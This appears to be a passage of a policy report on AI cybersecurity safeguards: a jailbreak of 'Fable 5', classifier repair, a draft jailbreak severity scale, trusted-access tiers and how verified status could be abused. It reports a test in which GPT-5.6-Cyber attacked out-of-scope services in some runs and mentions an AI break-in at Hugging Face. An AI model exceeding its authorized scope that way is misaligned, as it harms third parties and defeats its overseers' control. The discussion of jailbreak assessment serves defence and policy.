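Anthropic complied but objected that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to withdraw a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It argued that applying that standard to every company would essentially stop all releases of leading models, since all of their safeguards are vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks. It accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a legal process with clear rules and technical evidence.

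Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* sets out the government's argument that national security is at risk if someone can jailbreak a leading model into producing offensive cyber capabilities and those capabilities reach the wrong people. On this view, the harmless first examples are only partly reassuring, because a technique that reveals easy flaws today might reveal difficult ones when used on a different codebase.

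The disagreement is therefore about whether to judge a bypass mainly by the answers it has produced or by the safeguard it has defeated. Anthropic designed its safety margin so that a small bypass would reach only low-risk requests, and the tests on other models support its claim that this is what happened. Other laboratories can repeat those tests, which makes the claim stronger than an assurance alone. But matching the outputs in one report with other models doesn't establish the limit of what the technique could produce. Finding that limit would take a systematic attempt to extend the technique to flaws that only Fable 5 can find.

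I think the government had good reason to demand that work urgently, but not to withdraw the model from everyone before seeing the results. The safeguards had already survived long testing, including by the government's own experts, and weaker models offered the same help throughout the withdrawal. Researchers at CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, later examined the safeguards as they were before and after the repair. According to Anthropic, they agreed that both versions were "extraordinarily strong".

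Critics of the companies also question who decides whether a jailbreak is serious. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, which Gleave co-wrote, draws on his experience as head of FAR.AI. The companies listen to FAR.AI's findings, but they contest the severity, set their own timetables for repairs and don't guarantee that they will act. OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers that offer a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks, so a researcher who breaks another company's model may have nowhere to send the result.

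The Fable 5 case fits that complaint in one respect, because Anthropic judged the Amazon finding minor and published its own evidence for that judgment. But it repaired the safeguard within about two weeks, under pressure that an ordinary researcher cannot apply.

### Retraining after a bypass

A developer can repair a classifier after a bypass by retraining it with added labelled examples that resemble the attack, without changing the model it guards.

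According to Anthropic, the new classifier blocks the specific technique in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases. In the remainder, the model may give some information, but not enough to help an attacker. The figure is weak evidence of how well the classifier blocks different techniques or untried variations, because a repair can fit the reported attack so closely that a modest change of approach defeats it.

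The Amazon technique looked much like ordinary maintenance, so a classifier broad enough to catch it and its close relatives will also catch real maintenance. That probably explains the extra false positives in routine coding. This was a lot of disruption for a finding that Anthropic itself had rated as minor, and most of it fell on developers. Developers would have been better off if Anthropic had left the classifier alone, but the government might not have restored access.

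Retraining can also reopen old gaps. When Anthropic strengthened the action classifier in Claude Code, the new version missed about 2% of the attacks that the old one had caught. A developer therefore needs to keep every past jailbreak and test each new version against all of them, along with a large set of harmless requests. Without the harmless requests, every test result could keep improving while the classifier blocked so much legitimate work that the product became useless for programming.

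Anthropic has tried to shorten the time between finding a bypass and repairing it. It opened a HackerOne programme where researchers can submit possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, and announced a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. It also promised the US government early access to models that substantially advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. Government testers can then attack both before release and independently test each repair afterwards.

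### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

In June, neither the company nor the government had an agreed definition of a serious jailbreak to refer to. Software security has a standard scale for ordinary flaws, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates their severity from 0 to 10. In early July, Anthropic published a draft equivalent for jailbreaks, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale (CJS). It was developing the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme to give defenders access to its most capable cyber models.

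The draft has five levels, from CJS-0 for informational findings to CJS-4 for critical ones. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | What it measures | What gives a high score | What gives a low score |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Capability gain** | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Expert-level results, or a large saving of time for experts | Results that scanners or weaker models already provide |
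| **Breadth** | How many different offensive tasks the technique works on | Many targets and types of attack | A single vulnerability |
| **Ease of weaponization** | How much effort it takes to turn the technique into a working attack | One prompt that works on the first or second try | Skilled prompting and many retries |
| **Discoverability** | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | The technique is already public | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted researcher keeps it confidential |

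Capability gain depends on whether the output would help somebody who already knows cybersecurity, while ease of weaponization depends on how good the attacker must be at prompting language models. If a technique produces ten possible exploits and only an expert can tell which one works, its capability gain is lower because the attacker still needs that expertise.

#### From four scores to one level

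The assessor adds the four scores to get a provisional level. Adding makes sense if each point stands for a multiple rather than a fixed amount, because adding the scores then has the same effect as multiplying the underlying quantities. For example, a technique twice as broad and twice as easy to obtain would be about four times as serious.

Simply adding up the scores would overrate a jailbreak that is public, broad and easy to use but gives attackers nothing new, because it would still earn points on those three axes. Under the draft, scoring therefore stops if the capability gain is zero, and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

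Suppose somebody finds a prompt that reliably makes Fable 5 write the login exploit from the earlier example. If free tools can already detect and exploit that flaw, the capability gain is zero and the finding is informational, however easy the prompt is to copy. The flaw is still a serious problem for the owner of the login service, but the model has not made it worse.

Assessors may raise the provisional level but cannot lower it. They might raise it if the jailbreak has revealed a critical new flaw in widely used software, if no repair is possible soon, or if the technique becomes more dangerous when combined with others. The rule protects against underrating a narrow, unreliable technique that has produced one very dangerous result.

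#### The Log4Shell example

Anthropic uses the Log4Shell flaw to show how a rating changes over time. In two versions of the example, a jailbroken model finds the flaw in December 2021, when Anthropic assumes in its draft that no other tool could. In the third, a present-day model does the same thing, but the capability gain is zero. The first two versions get higher ratings, and the third is rated CJS-0.

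A severity rating therefore needs a date. The capability gain usually falls as other models improve, but discoverability can rise overnight if somebody publishes the technique. A jailbreak rated moderate when only one researcher knew about it could then become severe, even if the model hasn't changed. Providers therefore have reason to repair a confidential finding before its severity rises.

If widely available models could do everything in the report, the Amazon finding's capability gain was close to zero, and it would probably rate CJS-0 or CJS-1 on the scale. Anthropic has an obvious interest in a scale that rates the company's own worst episode so low. Rating a bypass by its capability gain is still sound, because a government gains little security by restricting a model for abilities available elsewhere.

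#### Who assigns the score

A common scale would help most with the disputes that Gleave describes, but only if somebody other than the developer can assign the scores. The rule against lowering a level applies only to the final adjustment, so a developer can still give low scores on the four axes. Capability gain is the easiest to contest, because it depends on which rival models the assessor tries and how hard the assessor works to get the same result from them. Publishing those comparisons, as Anthropic did with the models it tested in June, at least lets others challenge them.

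Anthropic presented the draft as a starting point for discussion. It committed to start deploying preliminary protections as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe class, such as one that attackers are using to cause devastating damage to power grids or banks.

Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, reported that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had proposed a rating system in November. The system, in the style of CVSS, grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria closely resemble three of Anthropic's four axes, though it is unclear whether the Forum built directly on the July draft. The system could give companies a shared vocabulary, but they would still be grading their own failures unless governments or independent testers also used it.

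## Adjusting the safeguards for verified professionals

A penetration tester with a signed contract can send the same text as an intruder, so even a well-tuned classifier will treat them alike. Providers address this with trusted access programmes, which verify who a user is and loosen the safeguards on that user's account. Providers can loosen the safeguards in several ways, which differ in cost and risk.

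### What a provider can change

| Change | What it needs | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Raise the threshold** | A setting for each account, which the system reads when it compares scores | The looser limit also covers harmful requests that the user has no reason to make |
| **Stop blocking some categories but keep logging them** | A classifier that can tell the categories apart, and somebody to review the logs | The provider discovers misuse only after the user has the answer |
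| **Serve the same model with fewer classifiers** | A separate version of the service that only approved accounts can reach | Anyone who takes over an approved account gets most of the model's abilities |
| **Serve a model trained to refuse less** | Further training, and a second set of weights to test and host | If the classifiers are off too, little remains to stop a harmful request |
| **Give the user only finished results** | A product that writes the prompts itself and returns a fixed kind of output | The results may themselves help an attacker |

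Raising the threshold is the simplest change, but it is crude because it doesn't distinguish between types of request. Suppose a classifier scores a request for an exploit at 0.95 and a request for ransomware at 0.97. If the provider raises a tester's threshold from 0.91 to 0.99, the tester gets the exploit but could also get the ransomware.

A provider can unblock a category of work for verified professionals. In an approval email, *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (September 2026), Anthropic told a customer that dual-use work such as basic penetration testing would "no longer be blocked by default". Cycode, a security company that joined the programme, said that blocks on prohibited uses were still "not subject to adjustment".

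#### Removing classifiers

Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are the clearest example of models that share the same weights but have different classifiers. OpenAI does something similar in Daybreak Blue, the lower tier of its programme for defenders, by removing the system-level safeguards that screen cyber requests.

How much adjusting the safeguards helps verified professionals depends on what the model refuses by itself. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) measures how often the company's models completed advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits.

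| Model and access | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, default access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, trained to refuse less | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, trained to refuse less | 95.0% |

Removing the screening helped with only about one more request in 200, because the model still declined nearly all the requests. Blue isn't meant to cover these requests, so the result doesn't measure how much Blue helps with defensive work such as malware analysis. OpenAI's announcement includes no comparable figure for such work.

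Anthropic's classifiers seem to do more of the blocking than OpenAI's, since Fable 5 scored zero on CyberGym because of its safeguards, not a lack of ability. The comparison is rough, because rediscovering a known flaw is milder than building a chain of exploits. But this difference may help explain why Anthropic can serve professionals by adjusting classifiers, while OpenAI also trains separate models.

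#### Training a more permissive model

OpenAI introduced the first of these models, GPT-5.4-Cyber, in April 2026. According to OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), the company fine-tuned GPT-5.4 to refuse legitimate security work less often and added the ability to analyse compiled programs without their source code. OpenAI considered its safeguards sufficient for a broad release of its general models, but said permissive models needed tighter controls on who could use them.

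A provider has to repeat this work for each new generation of models, and the first attempt may not remove enough refusals. When OpenAI asked for a tool that bypasses a Mac's password store and decrypts the browser's cookies, GPT-5.5-Cyber still declined, but GPT-5.6-Cyber complied.

Specialised training can also make a model worse at some tasks. GPT-5.6-Cyber scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of finding and reporting vulnerabilities, which OpenAI attributes to shorter, less detailed reports. Sol also did better on the standard version of ExploitBench. A defender whose requests are rarely refused may therefore be better off with the general model.

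An agent that refuses less may also attack targets its user never intended. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026) describes a test in which OpenAI gave models a difficult task surrounded by services that were easy to break into but out of bounds. GPT-5.6-Cyber attacked these services in 5.51% of runs. GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI trained to stay within the authorized scope, attacked them in 0.07% of runs, and in none when it was also given safety instructions. OpenAI based the test on its own models' break-in at the AI company Hugging Face in July, so the result may not carry over to unfamiliar situations.

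Behavioural constraints matter more once the content safeguards are looser. OpenAI advises Daybreak customers to run security work in a sandbox, without access to the open internet or sensitive live systems. In Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*, Alex Goller of the security company Illumio makes the same point, saying that enforcement "lives in your infrastructure, not in the model".

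A single model with an adjustable refusal boundary could eventually replace separate permissive models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes training that lets the company make the model more cautious with users it has flagged as potentially high risk. A provider could in principle use similar training to make a model more permissive with verified users, though the system card describes only the stricter setting.

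#### Giving users only the results

A provider can also let people benefit from a model without letting them prompt it. Since August 2026, customers on Anthropic's Enterprise plan have been able to use Mythos 5 through Claude Security, a product that scans a company's code. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that the user receives a severity rating and a suggested fix for each flaw. The developer from the login example could learn about the flaw and repair it, but could not ask Mythos to write the exploit.

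This behavioural constraint on the user suits people who only want their software fixed. It is no use to a penetration tester whose job is to demonstrate the attack. Some risk also remains, because an attacker who obtained somebody else's code could scan it for flaws. Even a suggested fix can reveal how to exploit the old version, as GLM-5.3 showed with the Firefox updates.

### How verification changes the cutoff

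In the earlier example, the threshold rule gave a cutoff of about 10. The table shows how the cutoff changes for verified users. The last column converts each cutoff to a score, assuming half the classifier's training examples were harmful.

| User and capability | Harmful requests | Cost of a false positive | Cost of a miss | Cutoff | Score threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any user | 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 10 | 0.91 |
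| Verified user | 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 100 | 0.990 |
| Verified professional who loses more from each block | 1 in 100,000 | 5 | 1,000 | 500 | 0.998 |
| Verified user, more dangerous capability | 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 10,000 | 10 | 0.91 |
| Verified professional, more dangerous capability | 1 in 100,000 | 5 | 10,000 | 50 | 0.98 |

As with account trust signals, the cutoff rises tenfold if verification makes misuse ten times rarer. If a block also does five times as much harm to a professional, perhaps because it interrupts paid work with a deadline, the cutoff rises to about 500. A request for an exploit with a likelihood ratio of 20 would trigger a flag for an unknown user but pass for a verified one.

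Unlocking a more dangerous capability can cancel the benefit of verification. If each miss does ten times as much harm, the verified user's cutoff falls from 100 back to 10. If each miss does 1,000 times as much harm, the cutoff falls to 0.1, and the system should flag even requests that look more harmless than harmful. Attacks on power grids could plausibly be that harmful, which is a good reason to keep some uses blocked for nearly everyone.

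The result depends heavily on how well verification works, and the tenfold reduction is an assumption. If checks only halve the rate of misuse, the cutoff rises from 10 to 20, and the exploit request is right at the limit. The rate also includes misuse by criminals who steal verified accounts or lie on their applications.

The likelihood ratio changes too, because verified professionals ask for different things. The ratio of 20 was based on exploit requests being much rarer in harmless exchanges than in harmful ones. If they are as common in a penetration tester's harmless exchanges as in harmful ones, the ratio falls to 1. The request then provides no evidence of misuse, and the provider has to rely on what it knows about the tester.

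A provider would struggle to set these thresholds precisely. Scores of 0.990 and 0.998 are so close that a small classifier error could be larger than the difference between them. Unblocking whole categories of work is easier to test and to explain to customers.

### Anthropic's programme

Anthropic introduced the Cyber Verification Program with Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, according to Helton. Users whose legitimate work was blocked could request a "safeguards adjustment" through the original application form, Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case*. The programme had one level of access, which unblocked dual-use work on Opus and later Sonnet models.

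Organisations could use Mythos, Anthropic's strongest cyber model, only through Project Glasswing. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) put their number at about 40 in April. Most verified professionals therefore had looser safeguards, but on a weaker model.

In October, Anthropic merged the two programmes and created three tiers. All three tiers include Mythos 5.1 and 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, so the tier now determines which work the safeguards allow on those models.

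| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Permitted work** | Incident response, malware analysis, detecting attacks, and checking reported vulnerabilities | Authorized penetration testing, exploit development, and building offensive tools | Authorized attacks on critical infrastructure, and research into the most severe techniques |
| **Typical user** | A company's security team, or an independent researcher | A penetration testing firm, or a company's own team of attackers | A team that tests power grids or transfers between banks |
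| **Approved users** | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |

The limits on how many people get access fit the threshold rule, since they tighten as the possible harm from a miss increases. Members of Glasswing move into Specialized Access. Companies that only operate critical infrastructure don't need that tier, and Anthropic recommends Defense Access for most of them.

Some activities remain prohibited in every tier: mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (which overload a system until it stops working), physical damage, extortion and election interference. Anthropic also prohibits any request with a stated malicious intent, though a careful attacker won't state one.

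This list omits hiding an attack from antivirus software, which Anthropic's July rules prohibited. Red Team Access explicitly covers adversary emulation, in which testers imitate real attackers' methods, and these often include evading detection. Anthropic has therefore probably relaxed that rule for approved testers, although its description of the tiers doesn't state this. The change would correct one of the weaker decisions in the earlier rules.

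By default, approval covers only work on the organisation's own systems, so a penetration testing firm needs separate approval to work for clients. In the usual arrangement, the firm's staff operate Claude and review the finished work before giving it to the client, who never prompts the model or sees its raw output.

Anthropic warns that refusals and classifier blocks may still interrupt approved users' permitted work in all three tiers. The programme adjusts only the cyber safeguards, so a malware analyst would face the same biology classifier as anyone else.

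### OpenAI's programme

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, alongside GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) presented it as a way to reduce obstacles for defenders, with more permissive models available by invitation. Trusted users still could not use the models to steal data, create or deploy malware, or carry out destructive or unauthorized tests.

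In April, OpenAI announced plans to extend the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and offered GPT-5.4-Cyber to users in the highest tiers. The planned expansion was much broader than Anthropic's release of Mythos Preview, though most of OpenAI's verified users got looser safeguards on general models rather than access to the cyber model.

By May, OpenAI had three levels: GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards, GPT-5.5 with trusted access, and GPT-5.5-Cyber. OpenAI trained the cyber model mainly to be more permissive and did not expect it to be much more capable. With trusted access, GPT-5.5's safeguards still blocked credential theft, malware deployment, and techniques for hiding on a system or keeping access to it.

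In August, OpenAI divided access for defenders into two tiers:

- **Daybreak Blue** removes the system-level cyber safeguards from general-purpose models. It covers tasks such as finding vulnerabilities, analysing malware and responding to incidents, and OpenAI recommends it for most defenders.
- **Daybreak Red** provides the specially trained cyber models for exploit validation, advanced vulnerability research and authorized security testing.

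Goller said Blue fixed a gap exposed by the Hugging Face break-in, when responders could not use leading models to help them. That case shows why a false positive may have much more serious consequences for a professional than for an ordinary user.

OpenAI kept the two tiers when it released GPT-6 Cyber on November 5. It gave the new model first to a select group of Red customers and planned to extend access to the whole tier over the following weeks. It also began opening GPT-5.6-Cyber to all Red customers and created a separate group within Red for defenders of critical infrastructure. In Blue, it extended early access to GPT-6 Astra to more organisations and to individual researchers.

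GPT-6 Cyber is rated Critical for cyber risk, the highest level in OpenAI's risk framework and one above GPT-5.6-Cyber. Starting with fewer customers makes sense because a safeguard failure could do more harm with a more capable model. By default, GPT-6 Cyber also accepts requests through OpenAI's programming interface only from approved networks, which makes a stolen credential less useful even if the thief's prompts look legitimate.

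### Google's approach

Google gave vetted defenders first access to Gemini 4 Argon when it launched the model in September 2026, according to Riley. This resembles one part of the other companies' programmes, but defenders who get a model early may still face the usual safeguards. The release alone therefore doesn't show that Google has an equivalent to Red Team Access or Daybreak Red.

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) described the leading laboratories as converging on selective access. They want to sell their most capable cyber models without making them available to everyone.

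### One penetration tester's tasks

Suppose a penetration tester has to triage a list of reported vulnerabilities (decide which are real and urgent), analyse a suspicious program, and then confirm that one flaw is exploitable and build a command-and-control tool, which sends instructions to computers the team has already broken into.

The table covers authorized work by testers who have any separate approval needed for clients. It is based on the companies' descriptions of their tiers, so individual requests may get different results.

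| Access | Triage | Malware analysis | Exploit validation | Command-and-control tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic: default** | Mostly allowed | May be blocked | May be blocked | Probably blocked |
| **Anthropic: Defense** | Allowed | Allowed | Partly allowed | Probably blocked |
| **Anthropic: Red Team** | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Probably allowed |
| **Anthropic: Specialized** | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed, including on critical infrastructure | Probably allowed |
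| **OpenAI: default** | Mostly allowed | May be blocked | Usually refused | Probably refused |
| **OpenAI: Daybreak Blue** | Allowed | Allowed | Sometimes refused by the model | Probably refused by the model |
| **OpenAI: Daybreak Red** | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Unclear |

Anthropic's Defense Access tier covers validating vulnerabilities, while developing exploits requires Red Team Access. These activities can overlap, as in the login example, where the developer validated the flaw by writing an exploit. Defense Access might allow a short script that proves the flaw exists, but it probably should not allow a polished tool that works against many sites.

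The limits of OpenAI's lower tier, Blue, are similarly unclear. In OpenAI's React example from May, trusted access covered writing an exploit but not running it on a live website. The August announcement lists exploit validation under Red, so a Blue user may get help with simple cases but be refused on harder ones.

Neither Anthropic's description of its tiers nor OpenAI's August announcement mentions command-and-control tools. Anthropic's "offensive tool development" probably includes them. OpenAI's position is harder to infer because, although Red covers security testing, the company has treated stealth and persistent access as grounds for a block. Testers who depend on such tools should ask the provider before planning a project around either service.

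For this tester, Defense Access or Blue would remove most of the obstacles in the first two tasks. The last two would probably need the next tier up. A company that employs both analysts and penetration testers can therefore limit its risk by giving the higher tier only to the testers.

### Evidence of what looser access achieves

OpenAI's completion rates are the clearest measurement of how access levels affect refusals, but they cover only advanced requests. Anthropic's description of its three tiers doesn't include block rates. Customers would benefit most from knowing what share of permitted requests each tier still blocks, broken down by task, such as malware analysis or exploit development.

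Anthropic reported that Glasswing found more than 129,000 vulnerabilities from April to July, of which 33,000 were high-risk (정, 2026, *앤트로픽, AI 보안검증 확대⋯전력망·금융망까지*). OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6-Cyber found over 400 flaws in the core of a popular operating system that could give an attacker greater privileges, as well as three critical flaws in a widely used database.

According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026), GPT-6 Cyber reproduced 1,724 Linux vulnerabilities and built working exploits for 948 of them. GPT-5.6 Sol built 166 exploits with the same research setup. GPT-6 Cyber also found 81 previously unknown Firefox flaws that Mozilla, the browser's maker, rated high severity.

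These results show that the models can do valuable security work, but not how much of that work depended on looser safeguards. GPT-6 Cyber differs from GPT-5.6 Sol in its underlying model and specialised training as well as in what it refuses. Irregular, an AI security laboratory, found GPT-6 Cyber broadly comparable to GPT-6 Astra, except that it did better on long tasks with many steps. Much of the improvement over Sol may therefore come from the newer underlying model.

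The Glasswing total has a similar limitation, because no matching group of organisations used Mythos with its safeguards on. A fair test would give comparable teams the same model and code, and vary only the safeguards. It would also count how many flaws the teams fixed, since attackers can still exploit an unfixed flaw. In October, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that Glasswing's partners had found many vulnerabilities but had not yet achieved "a sufficient reduction in cyber risk".

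## Deciding whom to trust and monitoring their use

Access tiers protect people only if the provider can tell defenders from attackers and notice when it has approved the wrong person. Helton, a security practitioner who joined Anthropic's programme in April 2026, compares this vetting and monitoring with the know-your-customer rules for banks. A bank verifies each customer's identity, learns what their normal activity looks like and examines riskier customers more closely. Trusted access programmes take similar steps, but under rules the AI companies write themselves rather than rules set by law.

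### An application step by step

Suppose a penetration testing firm wants Red Team Access so that its staff can develop exploits. According to Anthropic, the process runs as follows:

1. An administrator applies once for the whole firm, from a business or developer account. Approval covers only that account, so a firm with two accounts has to apply twice.
2. The administrator shows a physical photo ID, such as a passport, and may have to take a live selfie. The firm gives its legal name, address and business registration number.
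3. The firm describes its work and supplies evidence. A testing accreditation can be enough, as can a recent credit in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. A smaller firm without such proof needs at least a year of registration, public information about its services, two certified testers and a recent work sample or client reference.
4. The firm attests that it has certain security controls, including background checks, company-controlled devices and limits on outbound network connections.
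5. Anthropic reviews the application. It aims to take two weeks, but high demand currently makes reviews slower. If the firm already qualifies for Defense Access, it gets that tier while it waits.
6. The administrator turns on access for a particular group of users. Only members of the team named in the application can join.
7. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at any time if it sees activity that violates its policies.

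A rejected firm can reapply after seven days. Anthropic prefers evidence that it can check independently, such as an entry in a public registry, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. It has weaker evidence for the security controls in step 4. Its software can check whether a group of users has the right login settings, but Anthropic relies largely on the firm's word for background checks.

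OpenAI's process for organisations is similar. *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* explains that Persona, an identity verification company, may first check the business. OpenAI then decides whether the organisation is eligible and suitable. After approval, an administrator still has to enable Daybreak for particular users or projects. People who sign in to Codex through ChatGPT also have to switch it on before making a request. Routine work can therefore stay under the standard safeguards, which limits the damage from a mistake or a stolen login.

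Before OpenAI checks an individual's identity, it requires them to have a paid plan, a stricter login mode and a physical security key, a small device that proves the user's identity at login. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* adds that the identity check covers government ID and signals such as the health of the user's device. Users who later turn off the login protection can lose access and have to verify their identity again.

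### Who can apply for what

| Applicant | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| **Individual researcher, open-source maintainer or bug bounty hunter** | Defense Access only | Daybreak Blue only, from age 18 |
| **Company's security team** | Defense Access, or Red Team Access if it has its own offensive testers | Daybreak Blue, or Red with separate approval |
| **Penetration testing firm** | Red Team Access, with separate approval for client work | Daybreak Red for internal work, with a partner programme for client work |
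| **Government team** | Can apply for Red Team Access with evidence of its testing work | Separate application, for approved defensive work only |

The two companies offer individuals quite different access. Defense Access includes Anthropic's newest Mythos model, while OpenAI keeps its standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol for Blue users. An independent malware analyst may therefore have to choose between OpenAI's newest models and its looser safeguards.

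Specialized Access has the strictest review. An applicant must show that it is authorized to test systems such as power grids, and must explain which tasks Red Team Access doesn't allow. Anthropic reviews every application in depth with the US government and has set no target for how long the reviews take.

An October version of the programme's page also listed reasons an organisation might not get access. Anthropic said it considers whether somebody could divert the model's capabilities to another use, and whether access "could be compelled", for example by a government ordering a company to hand over its account. It also takes more care with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. These customers may have lawful reasons to break into systems, so a contract proving that the work is authorised doesn't show that it is defensive.

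A later version of the page omits this list but explains how government red teams can apply, so the caution isn't a ban on government users. OpenAI's August terms allow government users to do authorized defensive work but forbid offensive operations. Contractors can use the government programme only for the approved government work, not for their own security or products.

### What users accept in exchange for fewer blocks

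LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) describes specialists in Anthropic's programme as accepting closer monitoring in exchange for using Claude without its filters. Some filters remain, but monitoring replaces much of the blocking. If the system gives a tester a working exploit, the provider can look for misuse only afterwards, and needs records to do so.

#### Retention and human review

Anthropic therefore requires data retention for nearly everyone in the programme and, by default, human review of automated safety flags. Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that offers Claude, doesn't yet support this human review, so only customers with a retention exemption can use the programme there.

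In April 2026, Anthropic did not accept organisations with zero data retention into the programme. Under this arrangement, the provider doesn't keep an organisation's prompts and responses. Organisations with an exemption for Fable or Mythos can now join without retention, but only for internal work. This lets companies with strict confidentiality duties take part, but it also removes the main way of investigating their use later, so Anthropic has to rely more on its original decision to approve them.

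OpenAI handles data retention separately from Daybreak approval. An organisation that wants zero data retention has to request it, and for GPT-6 Cyber it generally also has to set up a system called Private Safety Processing.

#### Logins and API keys

Ordinary two-step login can fail if someone types a code into a fake website, because the thief can immediately enter that code on the real site. Phishing-resistant login uses a cryptographic credential that works only with the real site, so the user has no code to give away. Anthropic already requires this for its two higher tiers and will require it for Defense Access from December 15, 2026.

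On the same date, Defense Access will stop accepting API keys, the strings of characters that programs use to identify themselves. It currently allows keys that last up to seven days, so a thief who copied one could use the model with looser safeguards for up to a week. Anthropic recommends Workload Identity Federation instead, in which a program proves its identity through its company's existing systems and receives a short-lived credential.

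These measures are behavioural constraints on the user, imposed in exchange for a looser classifier. Like a sandbox, an expired credential works however convincing the prompt is, so a thief can't use it to reach the model. Anthropic also automatically enforces its Red Team Access limit of 75 users, including administrators. If an organisation exceeds the limit, everyone there loses access until the number comes down. These constraints control who can reach the model, but they don't control what an approved person asks it to do.

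Strict login rules can lock out legitimate users. OpenAI warns individuals that they may permanently lose their accounts if they lose every sign-in method and recovery key. That seems a reasonable risk for a professional who keeps a spare key, but it is a burden for a volunteer who maintains open-source software.

### Serving clients

Anthropic's ordinary approval covers only internal use, which includes bug bounty research if the researcher works independently and follows the bounty's rules. Anthropic divides work for customers into three types, according to how much control the customer has over the model:

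| Type | What the customer can do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| **Managed service** | Receive finished work that the firm's staff have produced with Claude and reviewed | Open to applications |
| **Constrained product** | Use a tool built on Claude without directing the model or seeing its raw output | Open for Defense Access, with data retention |
| **Unconstrained product** | Use any other product, such as one that lets customers write prompts | Not yet available |

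For example, a firm that tests a client's login service and delivers a report runs a managed service. If it sells a scanner that lists flaws when the client presses a button, it offers a constrained product. Adding a chat box for questions about those flaws would make the product unconstrained, because the client could then ask for an exploit.

The distinction makes sense because Anthropic has vetted the firm but not its customers. The more control a customer has, the more the firm passes on its trusted status. A constrained product still carries some risk because a customer could submit stolen code, so the firm has to check what its customers scan.

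Each service or product needs its own approval, and a company officer has to sign off on the application. Anthropic aims to decide in about a week. Serving customers without approval is grounds for removal from the programme.

OpenAI doesn't allow ordinary Daybreak members to use their access for customers. Its rules allow work on systems others own, with explicit authorization, but its onboarding guide excludes "externally offered security services". A penetration testing firm could easily misread the permission to test other people's systems as permission to serve clients.

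Such a firm probably needs the Daybreak Partner Program. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* reports that partners can now build the models into products and managed services for their clients. This should reach many more defenders than direct access alone, but OpenAI will depend on its partners to notice when a client is an attacker.

### How people can abuse trusted status

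Anthropic considered which customers to exempt from its classifiers before it had a cyber programme. Its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), which covers safeguards against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, describes an exemption for some customers with a legitimate need. They could use models without the classifiers after a manual check of their organisation's legitimacy, security and compliance with Anthropic's policies.

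According to the report, an attacker could exploit these exemptions by getting approved as a trusted customer or by stealing an approved customer's API key. Anthropic judged both unlikely because it monitored how trusted customers used the models and required them to meet security standards. It also paid outside companies to look for leaked keys and for markets selling keys from exempt organisations.

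That conclusion applies less well to cybersecurity. Anthropic assumed that somebody building a weapon would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, which gives a provider time to detect a stolen key, but an intruder may need only one exploit. Anthropic also aims to decide on Defense Access applications within two days and sets no default limit on users, so it probably can't examine each application as closely as it examined a small number of exemptions.

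Today's conditions address several kinds of abuse, but each leaves a gap.

| Abuse | What makes it harder | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Stolen account** | Phishing-resistant login, short-lived credentials and lists of approved networks | Malicious software on a tester's own computer can send requests after the tester has logged in |
| **Dishonest employee** | Background checks, limits on users and review of retained records | An attack can look like the employee's normal work |
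| **Front company** | Checks on registration, accreditation and past work | A genuine testing firm can also work for criminals |
| **Resale** | Bans on sharing access, limits on users and separate approval for products | A member can pass on a buyer's requests as its own |

#### Illegal resellers

Resellers already sell access to AI models without the provider's permission. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports a November 24 warning in which the NCSC linked the falling cost of AI-assisted attacks to widely available hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers".

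The warning shows that attackers already have a market for access, but it doesn't mention verified accounts, so it isn't evidence that anyone has sold one. An account with fewer blocks should be worth more to the same buyers, unless an open-weight model already does what they need.

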